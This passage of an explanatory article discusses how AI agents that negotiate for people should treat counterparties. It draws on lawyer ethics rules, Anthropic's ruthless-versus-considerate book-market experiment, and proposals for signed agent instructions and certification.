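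A cancellation fee paid to the seller could cover some of that. It would also discourage excessive requests, since the best number of conversations in Xu and Zhu's market falls as cancelling becomes more expensive. At the least, an agent should say that an acceptance needs confirmation, give a time limit and promptly release the sellers it doesn't choose. Otherwise, sellers who are often let down may stop answering or quote higher prices.

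### An advocate with rules, or an agent that seeks a fair deal

One view is that an agent should act like a lawyer, getting the best terms it can for its principal within rules that apply to everyone. The counterparty can have an agent too, and neither agent has to judge who deserves more. The American Bar Association's model rules take roughly this approach. A lawyer must not make false statements of material fact to the other side, but under the official comment, statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. By that standard, Maya's agent could claim that $180 was its lowest price but couldn't invent an offer from Ben.

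This works less well when one side has a much weaker agent or none at all. Rules can also be enforced only where somebody can check compliance, and a lopsided deal may break none of them. These limits are the main argument for building concern for the counterparty into the agent itself, for example by having it reject deals that leave the other side with almost nothing.

But an agent that conceded more whenever the other side seemed desperate would be spending its principal's money on a guess, because it usually can't see the other side's limit. It would also give other agents a reason to pretend to be desperate.

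Anthropic's book market offers some evidence of how much agents lose by being considerate. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the company told half of the agents representing 201 employees to be ruthless and the other half to help make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku made about six times as much difference, so stronger models would have kept their advantage even if every agent had been considerate. Considerate agents could lose much more in a dispute between strangers over wages or rent.

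In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms to learn how they defend a client without crushing the other side, as Loupia recounts in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026). The report relied on unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment on it. The company's own position dates from April, when it wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*

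Anthropic is reportedly considering how often an agent should consult its principal and how far it should trust other agents. It has also explored a digitally signed document that would confirm the agent's instructions and the rules it must follow. Carla could use such a document to check that Maya's agent has the authority to sell, so she could rely more on the agent's confirmation. The document would have to leave out Maya's limit, or Carla would offer only $100.

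In its report on the book market, Anthropic compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. A duty to get the client the best price would not by itself protect the person on the other side.

Certification also wouldn't give everyone an equally good agent. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT negotiation study, told the Financial Times that agents could help people who have never been able to afford a professional negotiator. But she said the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most money.
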